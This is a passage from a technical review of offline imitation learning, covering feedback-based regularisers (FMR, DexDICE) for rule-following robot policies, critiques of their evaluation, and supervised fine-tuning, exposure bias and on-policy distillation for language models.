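|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clipped actions | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| 20, clipped actions | 758 | 802 | 241 |
| 1, valid actions | 161 | 341 | 184 |
| 20, valid actions | 794 | 738 | 267 |

At its best point in training, DRIL outperformed cloning by 61% and 112% in the two cases with one demonstration, but with 20 demonstrations it was 6% better in one case and 7% worse in the other. Petrazzini and Antonelo identified this point from the true game score, which an imitation learner does not have. By the end of training, DRIL was worse than cloning in three of the four cases. Larger ensembles and changes to the reward did not stop the decline. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

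The disagreement signal sometimes failed. For learners restricted to valid actions, the reward stayed close to $+1$ even when the car drove badly or left the track. This may be partly because the study measured disagreement as $a^\top \Sigma a$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the five predictions and $a$ is the learner's action. Small actions therefore produce small values, and an action of zero always counts as agreement.

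An offline version of DRIL could run the policy in a learned world model, as DeMoss and colleagues did with a different reward. But DRIL's five policies, like MILO's networks, can agree on the same mistake in an unfamiliar state, and the learner would then earn full reward there.

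## Testing regularisers meant to make imitation policies aligned

Weight decay, gradient penalties and DRIL's disagreement cost contain no information about which behaviour people want. For example, a policy can drive smoothly through a forbidden area. Two methods from 2026 add this information to offline imitation. In Poole and Lee's Feedback Manipulation Regularization (FMR), a person marks recorded actions as good or bad. DexDICE learns from two sets of demonstrations, one safe and one fast, and is designed to keep the policy to actions that appear in the safe set.

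### Return and the misalignment rate

Return cannot distinguish a forbidden route from an approved one that scores equally well, as when the car strayed onto the cycle path and still received its full return. It can also rank a policy that breaks the rules above one that follows them. In one of Poole and Lee's tasks, a hopping robot has to stay below a speed limit, but the simulator rewards speed. A policy trained by behavioural cloning on a mixture of recordings within the limit and faster ones received 126% of the expert's return and broke the limit on 51% of its steps.

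The misalignment rate of Poole and Lee counts violations directly. If $c_t$ is 1 when step $t$ of a rollout breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, the rate over $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t.$$

A robot that never moves may have a violation rate of zero, so the rate should be reported with a measure of ability, such as the share of runs that reach the goal. The rate also depends on the length of the run. A robot that spends 10 steps in a forbidden flower bed and reaches its goal after 100 steps has a rate of 10%. If it does the same damage but takes 1,000 steps to reach the goal, its rate is 1%.

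### How FMR uses feedback

FMR starts from recordings in which some actions carry feedback $h$, usually $-1$ for bad or $+1$ for good. Each action $a$ in a recorded state then gets a temperature $\tau(s,a)$. If the recorded action is bad, its temperature is $\beta^{-h}$, which equals $\beta$ for $h = -1$, and all other actions keep a temperature of 1. If the recorded action is good, every other action gets the temperature $\beta^{h}$. Dividing the policy's probabilities by these temperatures and rescaling them gives a corrected policy,

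$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\tau(s,a)\,Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{a'} \frac{\pi(a' \mid s)}{\tau(s,a')}.$$

The KL divergence from the current policy to the corrected one is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_\tau) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \tau(s,a) + \log Z(s).$$

FMR keeps only the first term, averages it over the recorded states, multiplies it by a strength $\alpha$, and adds it to the loss of any imitation method. With the usual settings of $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$, an action marked bad adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ times its probability to the loss. An action marked good adds 2.3 times the combined probability of all the other actions. If the evaluator presses the key twice in quick succession, $h$ becomes $-2$ and the penalty doubles to 4.6 times the action's probability.

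Poole and Lee treat the dropped term, $\log Z$, as a constant, but it depends on the policy. If the policy takes a single bad action with probability $p$, then $Z = 1 - 0.9p$, and the complete divergence is $2.3p + \log(1-0.9p)$. This rises until $p$ is about 0.68, then falls to zero at $p = 1$, so it would not penalise a policy that always takes the bad action. Lowering that policy's only nonzero probability and rescaling gives the same policy.

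The shortened term is therefore the better regulariser, since it always pushes $p$ down. It is also justified because the full divergence has the same gradient as its first term when training holds the corrected policy fixed during each update.

The penalty is at most 2.3 per mark, but the log loss of cloning grows without limit as the probability of a recorded action approaches zero. FMR combined with cloning therefore never reduces the probability of a recorded bad action to zero. The table shows the probability of the bad action that minimises the combined loss in a state with two possible actions, when a person has marked every record of the bad one.

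| Share of records with the bad action | Cloning | Cloning with FMR | Cloning after deleting marked records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.43 | No data |

Deleting the marked records works better in the first three rows, though it removes information about where the bad actions lead, which DemoDICE and ReCOIL can use. In the last row, FMR has an advantage because it at least discourages the bad action. But it spreads the probability it takes from that action over the alternatives without indicating which is right. With hundreds of possible actions, the bad one could easily remain the most likely.

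### Five tasks in Safety Gymnasium

Poole and Lee tested FMR in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks that report when a policy breaks a rule. In their adapted navigation task, an agent with a range sensor has to reach a fixed goal by an approved route, either PathM, which runs diagonally through the centre, or PathBB, which follows the right and then the bottom boundary. The agent cannot sense the hazards beside each route, which register when it leaves the route. In their three adapted velocity tasks, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2D have to move below a speed limit, and Poole and Lee call the desired gaits SlowSwim, SlowHop and SlowWalk.

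For each navigation route, people recorded 50 demonstrations that reached the goal without a violation. Both routes also used the same 50 imperfect recordings, which circled the goal without reaching it. Most of these crossed the centre, so they overlap with PathM much more than with PathBB. A human evaluator watched replays of the imperfect recordings and pressed keys to mark good and bad behaviour. The software applied each mark to the preceding 600 milliseconds.

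In the velocity tasks, the demonstrations came from trained agents instead of humans. The expert data came from an agent that had learned to respect the velocity limit, and the imperfect data came from different stages of ordinary training for speed.

Poole and Lee combined 10, 25 or 50 expert demonstrations with 50 imperfect ones (the 10-50, 25-50 and 50-50 settings). They repeated the scarcer expert demonstrations so that the imperfect ones would not outweigh them. For each setting, they trained five policies from different random seeds and averaged the last ten evaluations of 50 episodes each. The table gives the misalignment rate at 25-50, first without FMR and then with it.

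| Misalignment rate (%) | Behavioural cloning | IQ-Learn | DemoDICE | ReCOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | 42 → 10 | 42 → 14 | 39 → 7 | 12 → 1 |
| PathBB | 39 → 20 | 36 → 26 | 38 → 22 | 15 → 7 |
| SlowSwim | 18 → 3 | 17 → 3 | 9 → 1 | 0.4 → 0.04 |
| SlowHop | 51 → 20 | 58 → 24 | 24 → 6 | 14 → 5 |
| SlowWalk | 42 → 21 | 43 → 18 | 18 → 9 | 24 → 6 |

FMR lowered the rate in all 20 cases. It also improved aptitude on the navigation tasks. For example, cloning's success rate on PathM rose from 37% to 88%. On SlowHop, cloning's return fell from 126% to 105% of the expert's, which is an improvement because the extra return came from speeding. On SlowWalk, it fell from 99% to 79%, below what the expert earned within the speed limit.

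The gains were smaller where the imperfect recordings had little in common with the approved behaviour. With only ten expert demonstrations, ReCOIL with FMR reached the goal in 95% of runs on PathM but 71% on PathBB. DemoDICE hardly became more aligned on SlowWalk with the same number of expert demonstrations.

Most of the improvement from FMR came from the negative marks. When Poole and Lee removed the positive marks from the navigation data, ReCOIL's results with FMR changed little. The number of marked recordings mattered more on those tasks. With half of the imperfect recordings marked, the results were slightly worse, and with a fifth marked, they were barely better than without FMR.

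The uncertainty is larger than the number of test episodes suggests. The reported standard deviations of the success rates equal the spread expected between single pass-or-fail episodes, so they give little information about how much the five training runs differed. Comparing results across $\beta$ values gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. On PathBB with ten expert demonstrations, the misalignment rate was 10% at $\beta = 10$, 19% at 100 and 10% again at 1,000. The method gives no reason to expect this rise and fall, so differences of several percentage points between two settings may be noise. The consistent direction of the differences across 20 cases is stronger evidence than any single difference.

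### The same feedback in other methods

A method that receives feedback should beat one that doesn't, so Poole and Lee also gave the feedback to two competing methods. Dual Value Learning (DVL), the reinforcement learning counterpart of ReCOIL, used the marks as its reward. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) learns from pairs of short recordings, one of which is preferred. For CPL, Poole and Lee cut the data into 64-step segments and preferred the segment in each pair with the higher sum of marks. Both methods also received a positive mark for every expert action, without which they could do much worse.

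The table shows the results with 10 expert and 50 imperfect demonstrations. The last column comes from a separate test in which Poole and Lee cloned 10 expert demonstrations without using the imperfect data or the feedback. The figure in brackets is the success rate for the two routes, and the return as a fraction of the expert's for the three gaits.

| Misalignment rate | ReCOIL | DVL | CPL | ReCOIL with FMR | Cloning, expert data only |
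|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | 15.0% (0.86) | 30.8% (0.52) | 30.2% (0.57) | 2.0% (0.95) | 16.7% (0.71) |
| PathBB | 23.7% (0.59) | 28.7% (0.40) | 27.3% (0.57) | 9.7% (0.71) | 6.8% (0.85) |
| SlowSwim | 1.8% (0.97) | 5.6% (0.99) | 0.4% (1.00) | 0.1% (1.00) | 0.04% (1.00) |
| SlowHop | 15.7% (1.07) | 24.8% (1.14) | 7.1% (1.00) | 6.6% (0.99) | 1.4% (0.97) |
| SlowWalk | 34.4% (0.75) | 30.5% (0.94) | 41.4% (0.56) | 16.5% (0.69) | 7.1% (0.94) |

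FMR made better use of the marks than DVL on every task. A plausible reason is that a mark is a judgement of one action, not a reward to add up over a run. CPL was much closer to FMR on two gaits, and on SlowHop it had a lower misalignment rate than FMR with both 25 and 50 expert demonstrations.

Plain cloning of the ten expert demonstrations broke the rule less often than ReCOIL with FMR on four of the five tasks. It also succeeded more often on PathBB and earned a higher return on SlowWalk. Much of the misalignment that FMR removes comes from the imperfect recordings. On SlowSwim, cloning broke the speed limit on 23% of steps when the training set included the 50 imperfect recordings, and on 0.04% when it did not.

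PathM is the exception because its imperfect recordings contain long stretches of the approved route, and the marks identify those stretches. FMR is worth the effort in such cases. An engineer who already has ten clean demonstrations and a set of mostly irrelevant ones would do better to discard that set.

### Safe demonstrations that are slow

DexDICE shares some authors with DrilDICE and does not need labels on individual actions. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) observe that people who can demonstrate a task both safely and quickly are hard to find. It is easier to ask one driver to be careful and another to be fast. The learner then has safe demonstrations (with distribution $d_S$), fast demonstrations that may break the rules ($d_P$), and a larger set of unlabelled recordings ($d_U$).

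If DemoDICE's objective were used to combine the two drivers' data, with the fast driver as the expert and the careful driver's data in place of the full recordings, its distance penalty, with strength $\alpha$, would pull the policy towards what the careful driver does most often, including going slowly. For example, in a single choice between an unsafe shortcut, a quick safe road and a slow safe road, the fast driver might pick them 49%, 50% and 1% of the time, and the careful driver 0%, 10% and 90%.

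| Chosen road | Unsafe shortcut | Quick safe road | Slow safe road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Distance penalty, $\alpha = 1$ | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Distance penalty, $\alpha = 4$ | 0% | 27% | 73% |
| Support constraint | 0% | 98% | 2% |

A support constraint only forbids what the careful driver never does. It requires $d_\pi(s,a)$ to be zero wherever $d_S(s,a)$ is zero, and otherwise leaves the policy free to imitate the fast driver. Seo and colleagues tried a wide range of penalty strengths in a small grid world where they could compute both solutions exactly. The distance penalty reduced returns when the safe demonstrations were poor, while the support constraint kept returns high and costs low.

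If the learner knew the exact probabilities, even a tiny penalty would rule out the shortcut, because the careful driver never takes it. With finite data, the learner has to estimate which actions the careful driver never takes. DexDICE trains a classifier to distinguish the safe demonstrations from the unlabelled ones, and accepts a state-action pair if its score exceeds a threshold. The parameter $\kappa$ sets this threshold by specifying what share of the safe data the classifier may wrongly reject, usually 1%.

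Each unlabelled record then gets a cloning weight like DemoDICE's, with a bonus $\lambda$ for accepted pairs:

$$w(s,a) = \exp\Big(\log\frac{d_P(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)} + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}_S(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s) - 1\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}_S$ is 1 for accepted pairs and 0 for the rest, and $\nu$ has the same role as in DemoDICE. Accepted pairs count $e^\lambda$ times as much as they otherwise would, which is 148 times for $\lambda = 5$. For any finite $\lambda$, rejected pairs keep some weight, so in practice the constraint works as a strong preference.

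### The guarantee and the policy that runs

Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an ideal policy that stays within the accepted pairs never enters the unsafe region. The proof assumes, among other things, that every action in the safe demonstrations is safe. Their benchmark doesn't guarantee this, because it labels a demonstration safe if its total cost stays below a limit of 20, 40 or 80. A "safe" demonstration may therefore contain dozens of violations, which the classifier learns to accept.

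The trained policy also differs from the ideal one because it draws actions from a normal distribution, which gives every action some probability. On six tasks, an average of 15% of its actions fell outside the accepted set, and on HalfCheetah 38% did. Adjusting each action during the run until the classifier accepted it reduced the average to 0.9%. The mean cost fell from 0.45 to 0.36 of the limit, and the mean return fell from 0.65 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

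### Costs and returns of DexDICE

The main test covered 38 simulated tasks, with ten safe and ten fast demonstrations for each. In the table, a cost of 1 is the limit for the task, and the number in brackets is the number of tasks on which the method stayed within that limit. DemoDICE-S and DemoDICE-U both use the distance penalty, but DemoDICE-S reweights only the safe demonstrations and DemoDICE-U reweights all the recordings. TraC, a safe reinforcement learning method, received estimated labels in place of true rewards and costs.

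| Return / cost (tasks within limit) | Safety Gymnasium, 21 tasks | Bullet Safety Gym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the fast demonstrations | 0.46 / 1.99 (3) | 0.57 / 1.47 (1) | 0.76 / 1.68 (1) |
| Cloning only accepted records | 0.13 / 1.44 (7) | 0.44 / 0.98 (4) | 0.25 / 0.50 (8) |
| DemoDICE-U | 0.47 / 1.84 (10) | 0.63 / 1.41 (2) | 0.71 / 1.79 (0) |
| DemoDICE-S | 0.27 / 0.68 (18) | 0.46 / 1.02 (5) | 0.33 / 0.28 (9) |
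| TraC | 0.19 / 0.86 (14) | 0.35 / 0.53 (6) | 0.23 / 0.04 (9) |
| DexDICE | 0.37 / 0.71 (17) | 0.59 / 0.63 (7) | 0.50 / 0.69 (7) |

Among the methods whose average cost was within the limit, DexDICE had the highest average return in each group. On 19 of the 38 tasks, it was the best method within the limit or tied for best. But DemoDICE-S was slightly safer, staying within the limit on 32 tasks compared with 31 for DexDICE. On the driving simulator MetaDrive, four baselines stayed within the limit more often than DexDICE, and TraC's average cost was a small fraction of DexDICE's.

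Simpler methods did better than DexDICE on some individual tasks. On Hopper, cloning only the accepted records achieved a return of 0.84 with a cost of zero, while DexDICE achieved 0.36 with a cost of 0.40. On one hard MetaDrive task, DexDICE exceeded the cost limit by 76%, while DemoDICE-S achieved nearly the same return with a cost of less than half the limit.

The comparison with the two DemoDICE versions does not isolate the effect of the support constraint. DemoDICE-S could only copy actions from ten recordings, so its low returns may come from too little data as well as from the pull towards slow behaviour. DemoDICE-U had all the data but a penalty weight of only 0.1. In the three-road example, a weight that small causes almost no slowness, and a larger one might have made DemoDICE-U safer. The grid-world test covered many weights, so it is better evidence of the constraint's effect.

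Seo and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot to drive past two obstacles to a goal. One operator recorded 114 runs by joystick, deliberately driving fast in 10 and carefully in another 10. They tested each method in ten trials.

| Method | Reached the goal | Time to goal | Steps too close to an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the careful runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.8% |
| Cloning only accepted records | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.4% |
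| DemoDICE-U | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.7% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0% |

The robot was as fast with DexDICE as with the methods that copied faster driving, and it kept its distance throughout. But the difference between ten successes and eight could easily be chance, and all trials used the same arena.

### When the labels and the score share a source

Poole and Lee write that they use the cost only for evaluation, but in the velocity tasks they also used it to produce the feedback, turning each cost violation into a negative mark. FMR therefore learned from recorded steps labelled with the same cost that later determined its score, while ReCOIL without FMR received no such labels. The large reductions on these tasks, up to 98%, show that a policy can learn a speed limit from recordings of who broke it, but not that it would learn what people want from the marks they would give.

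The programs also placed marks differently for each task. On Hopper, they marked the start of each violation and the 50 steps after it. On Walker2D, they also marked the 15 steps before a fall, which adds information about aptitude that the speed limit does not contain. Poole and Lee doubled $\alpha$ for Walker2D and added positive marks to its expert data.

The navigation results are better evidence because a person assigned the marks by watching the replays. The person knew the approved route and the hazards stood beside it, so the marks and the score both still depended on that route, but neither duplicated the other. ReCOIL with FMR lowered misalignment by up to 92% on PathM and up to 67% on PathBB.

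DexDICE has a milder version of the problem. Its safe and fast labels come from the same costs and returns that score the policy, and the limit that defines a safe recording is also the limit the policy must meet. Seo and colleagues varied the thresholds for these labels on six tasks while keeping the test fixed. The policy met the limit in all 30 combinations of task and cost threshold and in 27 of 30 combinations of task and return threshold, so its safety does not depend on one particular threshold. Plain cloning in their main table learned only from the fast demonstrations, so its high costs reflect copying reckless driving and don't show how cloning would perform with the safe data.

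Both scores cover only rules written in advance. The hazards on PathBB detect some departures from the route, but a detour through a hazard-free area adds no penalty. A walking robot could drag one leg to stay below its speed limit and still have a misalignment rate of zero. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Physical AI* about a robot told to wash a cup. Even if the robot completes every motion, a separate observable test is needed to check that the cup is clean.

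### Choosing settings without rollouts

A regulariser is useful only if an engineer can choose its strength. Poole and Lee chose theirs by running policies in the simulator on PathBB with ten expert demonstrations, a setting they also use in their main results.

| Strength $\alpha$ on PathBB | Success rate | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 20.9% |
| 1 | 71% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 67% | 9.2% |
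| 100 | 51% | 7.4% |

An offline learner does not have access to the values in either column. Held-out log loss on the combined recordings would be misleading, because it is lowest for a policy that copies the bad actions as often as they occur. An engineer could instead hold back some marked recordings and measure how much probability the policy gives to the bad actions there. This would rank the penalty strengths in the right direction, but it would only cover recorded states and would always favour the strongest penalty.

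DexDICE gives an idea of how much rollouts can help with tuning. With $\kappa$ fixed at 1%, it met the cost limit on 31 tasks. When Seo and colleagues used the test results to pick the best of six values for each task, it met the limit on 36. They report the two results separately and base their main claims on the fixed value. For the real robot, they set $\kappa$ to 20% and checked the policies in a calibrated simulator before the trials. The simulator check is sensible engineering, but it is a form of environment access.

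Many comparisons of imitation methods tune on the true reward without treating it as extra information. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each candidate setting ten times during training, with ten rollouts each time, and kept the highest average reward. This favours settings whose scores fluctuate. If a policy's true success rate were 50% throughout training, the best of ten such evaluations would average 74%. Poole and Lee avoid this bias by averaging the last ten evaluations.

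*Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) selected each method's policy without the reward, using signals available during training, such as estimates of convergence. Under this procedure, the rewards of two adversarial methods varied widely. Selecting policies without the reward has become a research topic of its own, from Hussenot and colleagues' *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021) to *RACE* (2026), a method for choosing among saved versions of a robot policy without rollouts.

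### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair comparison starts by giving every method access to the same data, with the option of using less of it. Any method that adds imperfect recordings should be compared with plain cloning, trained just as carefully on the expert demonstrations alone. Poole and Lee ran this test, and it changes how their main results should be read. DexDICE's table would be more useful with a baseline cloned from the safe demonstrations, which Seo and colleagues included only in the robot trial.

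Every method in a comparison should also receive the same feedback. For FMR, this means giving the marks to simple methods too. The comparison omits the most obvious one, which is to delete the marked actions and run behavioural cloning on the rest. If FMR did no better than this baseline, any gains would come from the marks rather than the regulariser. The people who mark the actions should not see the cost function, and the test should include kinds of violation that nobody marked.

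*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) offers a workable convention for the tuning budget. On some of its tasks, it reports each method's expected performance when an engineer tries a fixed number of random settings and keeps the best. This lowers the score of a method with many sensitive settings. By this standard, Poole and Lee tuned CPL well, searching over segment lengths and three other settings, but they largely reused ReCOIL's settings for DVL. An offline comparison should also fix what information the engineer may use to choose settings, and exclude rollouts for all methods or for none.

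Neither study changed the simulated environment between recording and testing. Their policies reached unfamiliar states through their own errors, but not because of a heavier load, a slippery floor or a hazard in a new place. Marks and accepted actions both describe the original environment, so each method should be tested under the same set of environmental changes, and some of those changes should be excluded from all tuning.

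The last requirement is to report the return or success rate alongside any misalignment rate or cost relative to a limit, preferably for several strengths of the regulariser. Misalignment rate and relative cost measure different things. With a limit of 40, DexDICE's average relative cost of 0.71 would correspond to about 28 units of cost per run, which the benchmark counts as safe. On PathBB, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 100 lowered misalignment by about two percentage points and success by 20. Comparing misalignment at the same success rate can show whether one method is better or merely more cautious, which a single pair of numbers for each method can't.

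## Supervised fine-tuning of language models as behavioural cloning

Large language models also learn by imitation. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train them on a vast collection of documents, then on example answers written by people or stronger models. This second step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is behavioural cloning.

### Text as state, token as action

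For a prompt $x$ and a written answer $y_1, \dots, y_H$, the state at step $t$ is all the text so far and the action is the next token. With $N$ example answers, SFT minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{H_i} \log \pi\big(y_t^i \mid x^i, y_1^i, \dots, y_{t-1}^i\big),$$

which is the log loss of cloning. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the earlier training on documents uses the same kind of loss, so there the model clones everyone who wrote them. For the Llama 3 models, each action is a choice among about 128,000 tokens.

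Unlike in driving, the transitions in text generation do not have to be learned, because appending a token to a text always gives the same next state. A model can therefore write its own complete answers during training without access to an environment. The offline restriction only prevents it from asking the expert further questions.

The text also only gets longer as the model writes, so no state occurs twice in an answer. A car that drifts can return to the centre of the lane, but a wrong token stays in the state. The model can recover only by writing a correction, and polished example answers seldom contain one.

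If each answer receives a single score, the horizon-free guarantee for log loss applies, provided that the model can represent the policy that produced the demonstrations. A small model trained to imitate a large one often can't represent the large model's policy.

A language model agent that uses tools such as a browser again faces an environment it does not know. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes a web agent that receives the current page and writes its reasoning, a plan, a note to itself and a command such as a click. The website determines what the click does. Earlier pages do not fit in the model's input, so the agent's only memory is what it has written, and a wrong note can mislead it for the rest of the task.

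### Exposure bias

SFT trains a model to continue text written by an expert, but in use the model has to continue text it wrote itself. Language researchers call the resulting problem exposure bias. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues, and a well-known pessimistic version to Yann LeCun. In that version, each token is independently wrong with probability $e$, so an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

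*Beyond Exponential Decay* disputes the assumption that token errors are independent. Some tokens carry a far higher risk of error than others, and taking the most common of several sampled answers often improves accuracy. If errors built up uniformly, extra samples would mostly add failures.

A standard measure of exposure bias compares the model's error on its own text with its error on the expert's. *DistillLens* (2026) gives the formula for a student model $\pi$ that learns from a teacher model $\pi_T$. Let $R(l)$ be the student's total divergence from the teacher over $l$ tokens when the student has written the preceding text, and $l\,\epsilon(l)$ the total when the teacher has written it. The excess accumulated error is

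$$\frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)} \times 100\%.$$

If the student diverges from the teacher by an average of 0.02 per token on the teacher's text and 0.03 per token on its own text, at every length $l$, the excess is always 50%. Errors compound only if this percentage rises with $l$.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured both totals for a student model that handles images and text, on 1,000 held-out answers of more than 100 tokens. The gap between the totals widened with length. This confirms exposure bias but does not show that it gets worse as answers get longer, because the gap would widen even if the extra error per token were constant.

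*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) measured how far generated sequences diverged from real market data at each position. Its model generates streams of market messages rather than language, but it also works token by token. Across 4,096 test cases, the divergence was 3.1 times as high in the last 25 messages as in the first 25. Further training with a critic that scored whole sequences slowed this growth, but further training with log loss did not.

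### Models that imitate their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list that assigns a number to each word. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

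If accuracy stayed at 99% per turn, the chance of a faultless run would take 69 turns to fall to one half. But accuracy per turn declined during the run. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline is not just earlier errors carried forward.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but they still got worse when it did. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

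Unfamiliar states are only part of the explanation. A model trained to predict text learns that a writer who has made several mistakes will probably make more. This inference is sound for other people's text, but the model also applies it to text it has generated itself. The learner in the earlier drawer example made the same error when it treated its own random choice as an informed expert's. Training on more text of the same kind would strengthen this tendency, which is consistent with the finding that larger models were also affected.

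Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because they had been trained with reinforcement learning or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the input. Removing old turns from the input also helped models that don't write out their reasoning.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed failed attempts at a problem in the input of 11 models. Performance on eight reasoning tasks dropped by 10–20%, and the new errors were similar in structure to those in the failed attempts. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own correct judgement that the attempt had failed eliminated the effect.

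Together, these measurements support the claim that a model's own errors can raise its later error rate, but they do not support a universal exponential law. The later error rate depends heavily on training and the content of the input.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation addresses exposure bias by training on the student's own text. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model then computes how probable it would have found each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from an AI company, uses the loss

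$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the student's text before token $t$. A token to which the student gives probability 0.5 and the teacher 0.05 adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. If both give it 0.5, it adds nothing.

The score can show where a mistake begins. In one example, the student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The loss is high on the phrases that start the wrong line of thought and low on the wrong final answer, which is predictable from those phrases.

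Thinking Machines compares on-policy distillation to DAgger, since in both an expert judges states that the learner reached. It is therefore not an offline method, although a teacher model can judge millions of tokens with little computation. On-policy distillation raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 60%, which it had reached through SFT, to 70% with about 77,000 further prompts. Extrapolating a trend from smaller amounts of data, Thinking Machines estimates that SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach the same score.

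*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that distillation from a capable teacher works only if the two models have compatible patterns of reasoning and the teacher has abilities the student has not already encountered in training.

### Distillation for agents

For agents, the teacher's own judgement may become unreliable. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that the teacher assigned lower and lower probability to the student's text as a task went on. They infer that the student's mistakes had led to situations unfamiliar to the teacher. But the student's bad actions could also explain the decline, since a reliable teacher would assign them low probability too.

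Their remedy, Guided-OPD, lets the teacher take some of the turns during training, much as the expert can take some of the actions in DAgger's early rounds. The teacher's share starts at 100% and falls to zero over the first 80% of training. On its own turns, the student learns from the loss above. On the teacher's turns, it minimises the KL divergence in the other direction, which penalises the student for giving low probability to the teacher's actions.

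They tested three students on household tasks and science experiments in text worlds, and on a simulated web shop. The teacher, a 30-billion-parameter model, completed 27.7% of the tasks.

| Average success rate | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 6.6% | 17.1% |
| On-policy distillation | 11.3% | 16.1% | 21.1% |
| Guided-OPD | 15.0% | 19.9% | 25.4% |

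Withdrawing the teacher during training mattered. When the teacher's share stayed fixed throughout training, raising it from 25% to 75% improved the score for partly completed tasks but lowered full success from 16.1% to 14.8%. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that such students copy the teacher's intermediate steps without learning to recover on their own. The comparison doesn't include a student trained by SFT on the teacher's runs, so it doesn't show how much either method gains over plain cloning.

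Companies often sell access to their best models without revealing token probabilities. To train a student from such a teacher, Ishmam and Marino start with cloning, then have the teacher read the student's failed runs, find the first mistake in each and rewrite the student's responses from there. On a benchmark of web tasks, this method scored 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than cloning alone, reinforcement learning and other ways of using teacher edits.

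They also identified a drawback of training on another model's prose. The student's loss on the teacher's corrections was several times its loss on its own text. Most of that loss came from the wording of the reasoning, and only a few per cent came from the commands that fixed the failure. Their method therefore has the teacher write in the student's style and gives more weight to reasoning that makes the corrected command more likely.

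### Inferring a reward from the example answers

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward and then optimises it, needs only the original demonstrations. In the formulation of Zeng, Viano and colleagues, a policy that maximises a reward $r(x,y)$, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving a starting policy $\pi_0$, is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

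The method then chooses the reward that makes the demonstrated answers most probable under $\pi_r$. For a single demonstration $y$, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_r}\big[\nabla r(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

Each update raises the reward for the expert's answer and lowers the reward for answers the model would write itself, a comparison that SFT never makes. If the model has a habit that the expert lacks, such as padding its answers, the reward for that habit falls.

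The sum in the formula covers every possible text, so in practice the model has to sample its own answers. This is compatible with offline learning for plain text, because the transitions are known, but an agent with tools has to act in the environment to sample.

The advantage of inverse reinforcement learning over SFT is less certain than the gradient suggests. Any policy $\pi$ that gives positive probability to the same answers as $\pi_0$ is optimal for the reward $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$. So if the reward can be any function, inverse reinforcement learning and SFT have the same best policy. Any gain has to come from easier optimisation or from a restricted reward, which may generalise better from few examples. Offline adversarial imitation was in a similar position.

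PRISM, an adversarial method related to this approach, has produced gains in practice (*Beyond SFT-to-RL*, Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It works much like GAIL. After SFT on about 1.37 million examples, two discriminators learn to distinguish the model's answers from reference answers, one using the image description and the other using the reasoning. The model then learns to score well with both. SFT comes first so that the discriminators cannot separate the answers too easily.

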